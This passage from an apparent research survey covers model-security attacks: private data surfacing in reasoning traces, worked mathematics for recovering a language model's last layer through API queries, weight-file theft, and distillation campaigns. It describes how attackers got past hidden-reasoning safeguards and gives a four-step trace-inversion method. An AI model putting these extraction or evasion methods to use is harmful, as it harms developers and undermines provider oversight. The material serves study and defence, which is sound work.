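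In both studies the attacker asks the questions, so they already know most of what is in the context. They could steal the developer's methods from the trace, but they would find a stranger's password there only if the model had learned it in training.

### Training data or context?

Most of the private data that researchers have found in traces came from the context. Green and colleagues put the user's profile in the prompt, and the models in Qiao and colleagues' experiment drew their conclusions from tool results. In the genuine sessions they decoded, Panfilov and colleagues found 704 distinct items, including 279 file or repository paths. Of the 704 items, 640 also appeared in the visible part of the session.

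The other 64 items, including 11 API keys, appeared only in the reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that users may have deleted them from the visible text before posting it, or that they may have come from the model's memory, but don't establish which. "Memory" could also mean notes that an agent keeps between sessions, which are also part of its context. To show that an item came from training, a researcher would have to find it in the training data, rule out the context as a source, and show that the model couldn't have guessed it.

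Studies of unlearning, which is further training that tries to make a model forget particular data, come closer to such a test. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that one standard method seemed to remove hazardous knowledge when judged only by the model's final answers to multiple-choice questions, but the traces still contained hints about which option was right. *REDaCT* (2026) likewise treats traces as a route by which forgotten data can reappear, and counts unlearning as complete only if it removes the data's influence from both traces and answers. However, a model can learn the same piece of biology from hundreds of texts, so a hint of hazardous knowledge in a trace doesn't expose any one training record.

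Invented facts avoid this problem. In *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on short biographies of 60 fictional authors, each with a distinctive phrase. They then applied unlearning to the model's answers. Given the first six tokens of each phrase, the model produced the full phrase in 60% of answers and 83% of reasoning traces.

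Li and colleagues conclude that a gap between traces and answers neither proves nor rules out hidden memorisation. They had trained the model to recite the biography in its trace, and the unlearning had not targeted the trace. When they replaced the trace with a short neutral sentence, the phrase appeared in only 37% of answers. After a second training run, the same replacement had the opposite effect and raised the figure to 100%. With a different model, the phrase appeared in every answer but in only 8% of traces, because that model often put the biography outside the markers that delimit the trace.

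The experiment still shows that a trace can contain training data, at least in a small model that researchers have trained to put it there. The phrases were invented and the prompt supplied only their beginnings, so the model must have learned the rest in training. Li and colleagues make no claim about how often an attacker could exploit this in practice.

Barbero and colleagues recovered reinforcement-learning questions from an open model, which produced them where a user's message would normally be, not in a reasoning trace. The model also produced reasoning to go with the questions, but that reasoning didn't come from the training set, which contained only questions and answers.

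When a model is fine-tuned on another model's traces, those traces are part of its training data. Barbero and colleagues got Qwen2.5 7B Instruct to produce text that reads like a trace. They could say only that the text resembled possible training data, because the developer hasn't released the actual data.

Some of the commercial traces that Panfilov and colleagues decoded seem to contain memories from training. Given a problem from a 2025 mathematics contest, Claude Opus 4.8 identified the contest and wrote down the correct answer before doing any calculation. The provider's summary for users included none of this. In the same trace, the model also dated the problem to 2019 and wavered over the answer, so a reader who didn't already know the solution would have had trouble telling the true memory from the false ones.

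In another test, Opus 4.8's trace described weaknesses that car thieves exploit, while its visible answer contained only advice for manufacturers. None of these details were in the prompt. A trace can therefore reveal knowledge from training that the model leaves out of its answer, and it could reveal a memorised password in the same way. But the contest answer and the facts about cars were public knowledge, so neither example shows that a private record leaked.

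None of these studies ran the more direct test of planting made-up secrets in a reasoning model's training data, without teaching the model to recite them, and counting how often they appear in traces and answers. For now, an operator who finds a customer's password in a coding agent's trace should first suspect a file the agent has just read.

If the provider later trains a new model on the session, it should remove the password from the hidden reasoning as well as from the files and messages. A partly redacted log could make the new model more likely to memorise the password.

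## Recovering a model's weights through queries

Exact extraction recovers a model's weights. Functional extraction produces a model that behaves like the original, whatever its own weights are. If the target computes $f_\theta$ and the thief ends up with weights $\hat\theta$, the two goals are

$$\hat\theta=\theta\qquad\text{and}\qquad f_{\hat\theta}(x)\approx f_\theta(x)$$

for the inputs $x$ that the thief cares about. Even exact extraction usually leaves some freedom, such as the order of the neurons in a layer, which queries can't reveal.

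*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes accuracy, where a copy performs as well as the original on some task, from fidelity, where it gives nearly the same output as the original on every input, mistakes included.

A rival who wants to sell a coding agent needs only an accurate model, and usually gets one by distillation. The weights are more useful to someone planning further attacks. Ko and colleagues needed them to optimise the inputs that made Llama models reveal training data. Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune away a model's refusals or run it where the developer can't monitor it.

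Exact extraction is easy for very simple models. If the output is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs plus a constant, $n+1$ suitable queries give enough equations to solve for every weight. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) credits Tramèr and colleagues with showing in 2016 that linear models, decision trees and shallow neural networks could be copied with a moderate number of queries. The last layer of a language model is also linear, although the model as a whole is far from it.

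### How responses reveal the last layer

After reading a prompt $p$, a language model has condensed it into a list of $h$ numbers, the hidden vector $g(p)$. The last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix $W$ to give every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit:

$$z(p)=W\,g(p)$$

A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The matrix has one row per token and $h$ columns, where $h$ is called the hidden width. Carlini and colleagues give widths of 4,096 to 8,192 for the first Llama models, which had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The scores therefore contain much less independent information than 32,000 unrelated numbers would.

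Take a toy model with five tokens and a hidden width of two:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\\2&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Scores (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 4, −1) |
| Second | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 7, 2) |
| Third | (5, 5) | (5, 5, 10, 15, 0) |

The third list of scores is twice the first plus the second. Every later list will also be a weighted sum of the first two, because a hidden vector with two entries can vary in only two independent directions. The attacker can therefore find the hidden width, two, by counting the independent lists.

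The same responses nearly give away $W$. Put the first two side by side as columns:

$$\tilde W=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\\3&4\\4&7\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}=W\,G,\qquad G=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The attacker knows $\tilde W$ but not $G$, whose columns are the secret hidden vectors, so only four numbers are unknown instead of ten. More queries won't help, because a model with last layer $\tilde W$ and hidden vectors $G^{-1}g(p)$ would produce the same scores. That model's hidden vector for the third prompt would be (2, 1) instead of (5, 5).

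For $n$ prompts, the table of responses is $Q=WH$, where the columns of $H$ are the hidden vectors. The rank of $Q$, which is its number of independent columns, is at most $h$ and equals $h$ once the prompts are varied enough. Computers round their numbers, so real responses are never perfectly dependent. Attackers therefore use singular value decomposition, which measures how much the responses vary in each independent direction, and look for a sudden drop in that variation. Carlini and colleagues got the width right to within one on five of six open models. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768 because the model barely uses the other 11 directions.

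Most models also rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length before the last layer, so the hidden vectors lie on a sphere and the scores lie on a stretched sphere, or ellipsoid. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) shows on a toy model of width 64 that fitting this ellipsoid recovers $W$ up to a rotation. No attack on the scores can recover more. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) proposes using the ellipsoid to identify which model produced an output.

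### The 2024 attack and the changes to APIs

No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all the scores. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens and let customers add a bias $B$ to the scores of tokens they chose. A large bias pushes any token $i$ into the top five. If $y_i$ and $y_R$ are the log-probabilities then reported for that token and for a fixed reference token, the difference between their original scores is

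$$z_i-z_R=y_i-y_R-B$$

Repeating this across the vocabulary gives the full list of scores. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried it on five models that were on sale in January 2024:

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
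| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently discovered the same weakness, which they describe in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). They estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's width at 4,600 to 4,650 but guessed that it was actually 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and corrupted responses would inflate the estimate. They also guessed that the model used about 7 billion weights at a time. If both guesses are right, the last layer, with a vocabulary of 100,000, would contain about 410 million weights, or 6% of 7 billion.

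Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for a stolen last layer. Finlayson and colleagues argued that providers could leave the weakness unfixed, because customers could use it to check whether a provider had changed its model without telling them. For instance, if the scores change but still fit the same last layer, the provider may have altered a hidden prompt.

OpenAI and Google restricted their APIs. OpenAI stopped the logit bias, which users can set to make a token more or less likely, from affecting the reported log-probabilities. Developers in the forum thread *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* date this change to about 4 March 2024. The attack was still possible because the bias still affected which token the model produced, so an attacker could search for the smallest bias that made the model produce a given token. The best version of this search took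 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 for the original attack.

Newer models reveal less through queries. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, doesn't support log-probabilities. Google introduced them for Gemini in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*) but later dropped them. J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug and was told it was intended for all 3.X models (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). OpenAI, at least, still documents the bias setting.

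An attacker can still estimate a model's size if the API reports the log-probability of each generated token. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) sample responses to strange prompts until the same large set of tokens has appeared under every prompt, then apply the rank argument to that set. They estimate the number of layers from how long the model takes to start answering. Across 32 open models, their estimates of width were off by 23% on average and exactly right in four cases. For models with more than 3 billion parameters, their estimates of layer count and parameter count were off by about 53%.

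This attack recovers no weights, and for models with billions of parameters it needs more than 200 billion tokens. At the output prices in OpenAI's changelog for GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, this would cost between $100,000 and $2 million. It also wouldn't work on GPT-6 Astra, which provides neither the log-probabilities nor the temperature setting that the attack relies on. Ellis and colleagues describe a cheaper method, by Li, that needs only the model's text output. Li asks the model obscure factual questions that it can answer only from memory, and infers its size from how many it gets right.

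Providers could instead add noise to the scores, but this protects the width poorly. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) tested multiplying each response by a random factor. This degraded the model's output but didn't hinder the attack, because multiplying a whole response by one number doesn't change its direction. In Khilar's toy model, the width was still recoverable when independent noise was as large as the scores, though the error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise.

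### Why the attack stops there

The layers below the last one are nonlinear, so the rank argument doesn't apply to them. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to a second layer, and Khilar reports that nobody had done so by June 2026.

Khilar argues that a better technique would not remove the obstacle, because many different layers produce identical outputs. In one toy example, the inputs to a layer vary in only 8 of 64 possible directions, so 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in the layer's first matrix could be changed freely without affecting any output. An engineer could also add two identical neurons whose contributions cancel, and no query would reveal them.

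This explains why a thief can't identify the original weights, at least in a toy model. It is less reassuring for a developer, because a thief who wants fidelity only has to find any one of several equivalent layers, and Khilar doesn't prove that this is hard.

Some parts of a language model are easy to recover in isolation. One is the attention head, which sets how much each position in the text contributes to the result. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proves that about $d^2$ queries are enough to recover a single head exactly, where $d$ is the length of its input vectors. An input with one position shows how the head turns content into output, because all the attention goes to that position. Inputs with two positions are then used to find how the head divides its attention. Each of these queries gives one linear equation in the unknown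 weights.

For $d=4{,}096$ that is about 17 million queries, within the range of the 2024 attacks. But the proof assumes the attacker can feed in any vectors and read the exact numerical output, whereas a customer of a language model sends tokens and gets text. Real models also use many heads side by side, and Bhattamishra and colleagues show that different weights can then produce identical outputs.

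### Cryptanalysis of small networks

Cryptographers have recovered whole networks, though only small ones. Most of this work concerns ReLU networks, whose units output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged otherwise. With one hidden layer, such a network computes

$$f(x)=\sum_j a_j\max(0,\;w_j\cdot x+b_j)$$

As long as no unit switches on or off, $f$ is linear. When $x$ crosses the point where unit $j$ switches on, the slope changes by $a_jw_j$. An attacker who measures the slope at two very close inputs, one on each side of that point, learns the unit's weights up to a scaling factor and a sign. In deeper networks, the attacker must work through the layers one at a time, and finding the signs takes much of the effort.

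Researchers first posed the extraction problem in 1991, and it became prominent in cryptography in 2020, according to Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025). *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, their paper, extends extraction attacks to networks that use PReLU, in which a unit scales negative inputs instead of setting them to zero.

Some recent attacks use only the network's final label, such as "7" for a handwritten digit. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) reports copying networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 units each, trained on small pictures of digits and clothes. The copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random-noise inputs, so this figure doesn't directly measure agreement on real pictures. The networks were also small, with only 1,280 weights between hidden layers in the deeper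 one.

Larger networks remain difficult to extract. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) gave their attack access to the target's internal values and true weights, but it recovered none of the ReLU units in the deepest hidden layer of their largest network. It recovered 51 to 57 units when the units used Leaky ReLU, which lets some of a negative input through.

These results show that hiding the weights behind an API doesn't protect them in principle, and that labels alone can be enough to recover a whole network. They don't provide a method for language models, for several reasons listed by Carlini and colleagues. The attacks need inputs that can change by tiny amounts, but tokens are discrete. Language models also contain attention and other components that the attacks can't handle, mostly don't use ReLU, and are vastly larger than the networks in these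 results. Their APIs return numbers with limited precision, while *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that the efficient attacks typically need 64-bit arithmetic. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) concludes that complete recovery "remains impractical for billion-parameter models".

### Stealing the file

A thief who works for the developer or breaks into its servers can copy the file that holds the weights. The copy contains every layer exactly, along with any backdoor, and the thief doesn't have to query the model or calculate the weights.

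The size of a model's weights is one of the few natural obstacles to stealing them. If a model has 100 billion weights of two bytes each and its server can send out only 2 gigabytes a day, copying the 200-gigabyte file would take 100 days. A thief who first compressed the file to a quarter of its size would need only 25. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) therefore discusses limiting how much data can leave the servers and how much can pass between machines inside the data centre. Such limits are practical because these servers do one predictable job.

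A thief might also hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking responses. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a separate server that verifies the model's outputs, which detects this kind of theft but doesn't prevent it.

Differential privacy and adversarial training change which weights training produces, but neither makes the weights file harder to steal. Differential privacy could still limit what a thief learns from the weights about any one training record. The developer, or a company that fine-tunes and hosts its own core model, has to prevent the theft with ordinary security, such as access controls, encryption and monitoring of outgoing data.

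## Copying a model's abilities by distillation

A rival who can't access the weights can still distil the model, which takes only customer accounts and enough computing power to train a student model.

### How a student learns from a teacher

Suppose a rival wants its own model to repair code as well as the coding agent's core model does. It collects thousands of programming tasks, sends each one to the teacher through the API and saves the replies. It may throw away the bad ones, such as repairs that fail their tests. Then it fine-tunes the student on the rest. If a task $x$ comes back with a reasoning trace $t$ and an answer $y$, training adjusts the student's weights $\theta_S$ to minimise

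$$L(\theta_S)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,t,y)}\big[-\log p_{\theta_S}(t,y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the collected examples. This is the ordinary objective of fine-tuning, and only the source of the text is different. In the original version, which Google researchers described in 2015, the student could learn from all of the teacher's output probabilities. Commercial APIs now reveal few or none of these, so an outsider has to work with the text.

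The loss for one example splits into a term for each token of the trace and a term for the answer:

$$-\log p_{\theta_S}(t,y\mid x)=-\sum_i\log p_{\theta_S}(t_i\mid x,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})-\log p_{\theta_S}(y\mid x,t)$$

This is why a student learns more from a trace than from an answer alone. The answer to a hard maths problem may be a single number, and a student trained only on the problem and that number has to infer the steps between them. A trace gives it a target for every step, and each step is much easier to predict from the previous ones than the answer is from the question. The student also learns to write out such steps itself, so it can build on them when solving new problems.

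Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, compared training with and without traces using DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model whose traces anyone can read. They fine-tuned two small students, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on R1's replies. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Llama scored 42.1% before this training, 44.0% after training on answers alone and 59.6% after training on traces and answers. On JEEBench, which covers physics, chemistry and maths, Qwen's score fell from 28.3% to 21.6% with answers alone but rose to 43.7% with traces. Traces didn't always help. Llama's score on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, fell from 13.1% to 9.8%.

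A serious competitor would probably follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that combining distillation and reinforcement learning in this order produced students that were better at maths problems than either method alone did. Distillation made a student more likely to solve a hard problem at least once in many attempts. Reinforcement learning can then make those rare successes common, but it has nothing to reward on a problem that the student never solves.

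When the teacher model runs an agent, the customer's software has to execute the model's commands, so the developer can hide the model's reasoning about a repair but not the commands that carry it out.

### Authorised and unauthorised distillation

Most distillation is legitimate. Toner (2026) explains in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones. OpenAI sells tools that let business customers make custom versions of its models. Academics also distil commercial models for research, which Toner describes as widely accepted so long as they don't build a competing product.

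The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the large AI developers, counts distillation as authorised if it happens within one company or under a permissive open-source licence (*Issue Brief*, 2026). "Adversarial" distillation often involves covert access and a breach of the developer's terms of use. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, defines adversarial distillation more narrowly, as unauthorised extraction at scale to build models for a foreign adversary or for companies under that adversary's jurisdiction (*Adversarial Distillation*, 2026). This definition would exclude an American start-up that broke the same terms.

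Distillation uses the same training procedure with or without the provider's permission, and many of the requests are the same too. A customer who asks for a worked proof may want to understand it or train a model on it, and the provider can't tell which from that one request.

### The 2026 campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude on a large scale. By Anthropic's count, they generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

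| Company | Exchanges | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading answers for reinforcement learning; rewording replies on politically sensitive topics |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning and tool use; coding and data analysis; operating a computer; vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding; tool use and the coordination of tools |

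The two largest campaigns focused on the abilities a model needs to run an agent. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic made the attribution itself and says it has high confidence in it, citing IP addresses, request metadata, the timing of MiniMax's product plans and, in some cases, corroboration from other companies. Anthropic competes with all three firms and, in the same announcement, uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. DeepSeek had rebutted earlier allegations of copying American models, but US agencies have since made similar accusations. Javaheri and colleagues cite a September 2026 advisory from the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency about "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" by China-based companies.

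Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought it from resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests. Across all three campaigns, accounts averaged under 700 exchanges each, which wouldn't look odd for a busy customer. The pattern appears only across accounts, as thousands of variations on one prompt, shared payment methods or synchronised timing.

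Some of the prompts were designed to get around hidden reasoning. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This produces a new trace that a student model can learn from, though it doesn't recover the original.

How much data the companies got is uncertain. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, and compares it with the 6.4 billion that DeepSeek is thought to have used to fine-tune R1. A third of the total would be about 8 to 21 times as large as that, not larger "by orders of magnitude", as CNAS concludes. The companies' shares were very unequal. If DeepSeek's exchanges were of average length, it collected only 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning set, while MiniMax collected well over 100 billion.

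In September, Anthropic reported seven distillation campaigns that it attributed to labs based in China, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*. Anthropic alleged that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and had replayed saved blocks of encrypted reasoning to get the text of that reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes this allegation and Moonshot's denial in July that its Kimi K3 model was a product of distillation.

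OpenAI saw a similar burst of activity on 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests designed to extract hidden reasoning. It traced related prompts to a cluster of over 15,000 users. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether a single actor was behind all of the activity. OpenAI did not say how many of the requests succeeded.

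### Rebuilding a hidden trace

Commercial models' answers and summaries make poor training data by themselves. Zhang and colleagues therefore train a separate model to write the missing reasoning, which they call trace inversion. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker gives problems to a "surrogate", a model whose traces are visible, and saves its traces and answers. The surrogate can be much weaker than the target.
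2. Another model shortens each trace into a summary in the style of the target's summaries.
3. The attacker fine-tunes an inversion model to produce the full trace from the problem, the summary and the answer.
4. The attacker sends new problems to the target, gives its summaries and answers to the inversion model, and trains the student on the resulting traces together with the target's answers.

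The invented trace only has to give sensible steps from the problem to the answer, even if they differ from the target's real reasoning. Such steps are easier to find when the answer is already known.

The commercial target was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. Zhang and colleagues tried two surrogates, R1 and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from it. They trained each student on about 10,000 problems:

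| What the student was trained on | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 71.2% | 42.1% | 28.3% | 16.6% |
| Target's answers | 68.4% | 13.0% | 27.6% | 6.3% |
| Target's summaries and answers | 19.8% | 16.4% | 1.6% | 5.5% |
| R1's own traces and answers | 72.2% | 59.6% | 43.7% | 23.8% |
| Inverted traces, with R1 as surrogate | 76.0% | 52.4% | 43.7% | 19.9% |
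| Small surrogate's own traces and answers | 63.2% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 11.3% |
| Inverted traces, with the small surrogate | 73.2% | 48.3% | 31.6% | 16.8% |

Llama scored 52.4% on MATH500 after training on inverted traces, and 16.4% after training on summaries and answers. Its score before any of this training was 42.1%, so the inverted traces added about 10 points, and the rest of the gap is harm done by training on summaries and answers. Llama did better still, at 59.6%, when it learned from R1's own traces, so an attacker who already had R1 gained nothing for this student by querying GPT-5.4 mini. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that R1 is about as strong as the target, and expect inversion to help most when the target is far ahead of any model with visible traces.

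The small surrogate is the better test of that case. It scores 32.6% on JEEBench, while GPT-5.4 mini scores 85.1%. With inversion, Qwen scored 31.6%, well above the 19.7% it reached when trained on the surrogate's own traces but only 3 points above its score with no extra training. Llama's score hardly changed from its starting point. The attack clearly turns useless summaries into usable training data, but these students still scored far below the teacher.

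More data might narrow the gap. With R1 as the surrogate, increasing the number of queries from 5,000 to 15,000 raised Qwen's MATH500 score from 67.0% to 80.8%, and 10,000 queries cost only $173.28. Removing the summaries wouldn't stop the attack, since inversion from answers alone still brought Qwen to 41.6% on JEEBench. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, however, neither student beat its original score after training on inverted traces. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the inversion model writes in a style suited to maths. The coding result is weak evidence about agents in any case, because LiveCodeBench tests programming problems, not long sessions with tools.

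Javaheri and colleagues used a weak, ready-made model instead of training an inversion model. It expanded the summaries and answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6 into full traces, on which they then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. For Claude and GPT, they compared the expanded traces with real ones, obtained by the decoding attack that Panfilov and colleagues discovered. In a preliminary test with an open teacher, the student trained on expanded traces at first did worse than the one trained on real traces, but reinforcement learning closed the gap almost completely. With the Claude and GPT models, too, expanded and real traces led to similar scores after reinforcement learning. The students were all small and the tasks all mathematical, so it is still unknown whether the same holds for a large coding agent.

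### What exact traces add

OpenAI has studied this question for a more dangerous ability, carrying out cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes an internal study that tested how much more of this ability a student gains from a teacher's exact traces than from what a customer can normally see: final responses, summaries of the reasoning and interactions with tools. OpenAI trained one copy of the same pretrained student on each kind of data, all taken from the teacher's work on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks.

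After fine-tuning, the student with exact traces usually scored higher on cybersecurity benchmarks. After further reinforcement learning, it scored higher only when both students could use the most computation tested, and the other student scored higher when they had less, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* specifies that this is computation used while answering, not during training.

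OpenAI concludes that protecting traces can limit how much cyber capability a copy acquires, but the results support this only in part. The exact traces did help when the student had plenty of computation, as it would with a capable attacker. With less computation, the visible material produced the better student, which fits Javaheri and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning can make up for missing reasoning. The comparison also measures only what the traces add. Both students learned from the teacher, and hiding the traces does not prevent a copy from learning from the visible replies and commands.

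### Protecting the reasoning

Anthropic's main technical change binds each block of encrypted reasoning to its context, much as Panfilov and colleagues had proposed. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks that the block comes back with the same standing instructions, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if they don't match. A developer can choose to drop the block instead, and the model then continues without its earlier reasoning.

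The check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, it applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026. On four of these six models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it. This rules out the method Panfilov and colleagues used to read the reasoning in other people's published sessions. It also prevents a distiller with a banned account from moving its saved sessions to a new account.

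Anthropic added two classifiers to detect attempts to extract reasoning, and puts their false-positive rate below 0.1%. It also links signals from different accounts to find whole networks. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of a campaign's start. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic announced in October that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before.

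Anthropic made these measurements itself, on its own platform. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that attackers may have moved to other providers. The figure also counts only reasoning tokens, so it doesn't cover collecting answers and summaries for trace inversion or recording an agent's commands. MiniMax's alleged campaign for agentic coding could have gathered a great deal of useful data without extracting any hidden reasoning traces.

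Anthropic's protections also burden honest customers. Programs that shorten or rewrite a long conversation partway through may need changes. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some requests that its filters block, to make repeated attempts expensive, so customers may pay for requests blocked by mistake. Anthropic admits that it doesn't know how long the protections will keep working, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

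OpenAI likewise acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week, and it reports that attacks to recover earlier reasoning almost never succeed against GPT-6.2 Astra. But new routes keep appearing. After OpenAI blocked users from replaying reasoning into other models, the security firm Xint recovered reasoning through a feature that compresses long conversations, and OpenAI did not fix that flaw until October.

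CNAS notes that an attacker can spread requests for one model over the developer's own API and several cloud services, so no provider sees all of the traffic. Amazon, for example, promises its cloud customers not to share their inputs or the model's outputs with the model's developer. This protects ordinary businesses, but it also means that the developer, which is best placed to recognise a distillation campaign, can't see the part that runs through Amazon.

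### Making the output harder to learn from

A developer could let customers see the traces but make them poor training data. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known method, which nudges the teacher's choice of tokens, as it writes, towards ones that would harm a student trained on them. The developer doesn't know which student the attacker will train, so it uses a stand-in called the proxy, with weights $\theta_P$.

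Let $\ell(\theta_P)$ be the proxy's loss on some benchmark, and $g$ the direction in which changing its weights makes that loss rise fastest. Fine-tuning the proxy on a token $v$ moves its weights in the direction $\nabla\log p_{\theta_P}(v)$. To a first approximation, the loss then changes in proportion to

$$\langle g,\ \nabla\log p_{\theta_P}(v)\rangle\approx\frac{\log p_{\theta_P+\epsilon g}(v)-\log p_{\theta_P}(v)}{\epsilon}=\hat\Delta(v)$$

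where $\epsilon$ is a small number and all probabilities depend on the text so far. The left side would require a separate calculation for every token in the vocabulary. The right side needs only two runs of the proxy, one with its normal weights and one with slightly worse weights, and scores all the tokens at once. A token that the worse proxy finds more likely is one that would teach the wrong lesson. The teacher then picks its next token with probability proportional to

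$$\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log p_T(v)+\lambda\hat\Delta(v)\Big)$$

where $p_T$ is the teacher's own probability, $\tau$ controls how random its choices are, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence.

In one experiment by Savani and colleagues, the teacher kept an accuracy of 70%, but training on its traces made a student worse than it had been before distillation. Making the teacher's choices more random had the same effect on the student only once the teacher's accuracy had dropped to 20%. The proxy and the student were different models, so the developer doesn't need to guess the attacker's model exactly.

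But a higher $\lambda$ also makes the teacher worse. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports that with *antidistillation sampling*, the reasoning can contain meaningless fragments or switch between languages even when the final answer is correct. Both paying customers and attackers would notice this, and attackers could discard or rewrite the damaged traces.

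Most tests have assumed a student that trains on whatever it gets. *The Distillation Game* (2026) instead lets the student give more weight to useful examples. On two sets of maths problems, such students learned substantially more from defended teachers, and antidistillation sampling lost much of its lead over a defence that needs less computation. Javaheri and colleagues instead continued training their students with reinforcement learning after distillation. Settings that cut the teacher's performance by 10% or 30% had hurt the students, but the harm almost disappeared after reinforcement learning, and the students ended up better than one that had skipped distillation. Only a setting that made the teacher commercially useless, by cutting its performance by 86%, did lasting damage.

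Some newer defences alter the style of the reasoning instead. In *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), running the altered traces through a paraphrasing program did not restore their usefulness for training a student model. That is encouraging, but the program mainly swaps words and reorders sentences, while a real attacker could have a strong language model rewrite each trace from scratch. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* argues more broadly that results for these defences are hard to compare because they share no agreed description of the attacker.

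Altering the traces has a more basic limit, because the leading providers already hide them and trace inversion works from correct answers, however the teacher reached them. Altering the answers would harm customers directly. Providers have even less room to alter an agent's output, since one changed token in a command can break a repair.

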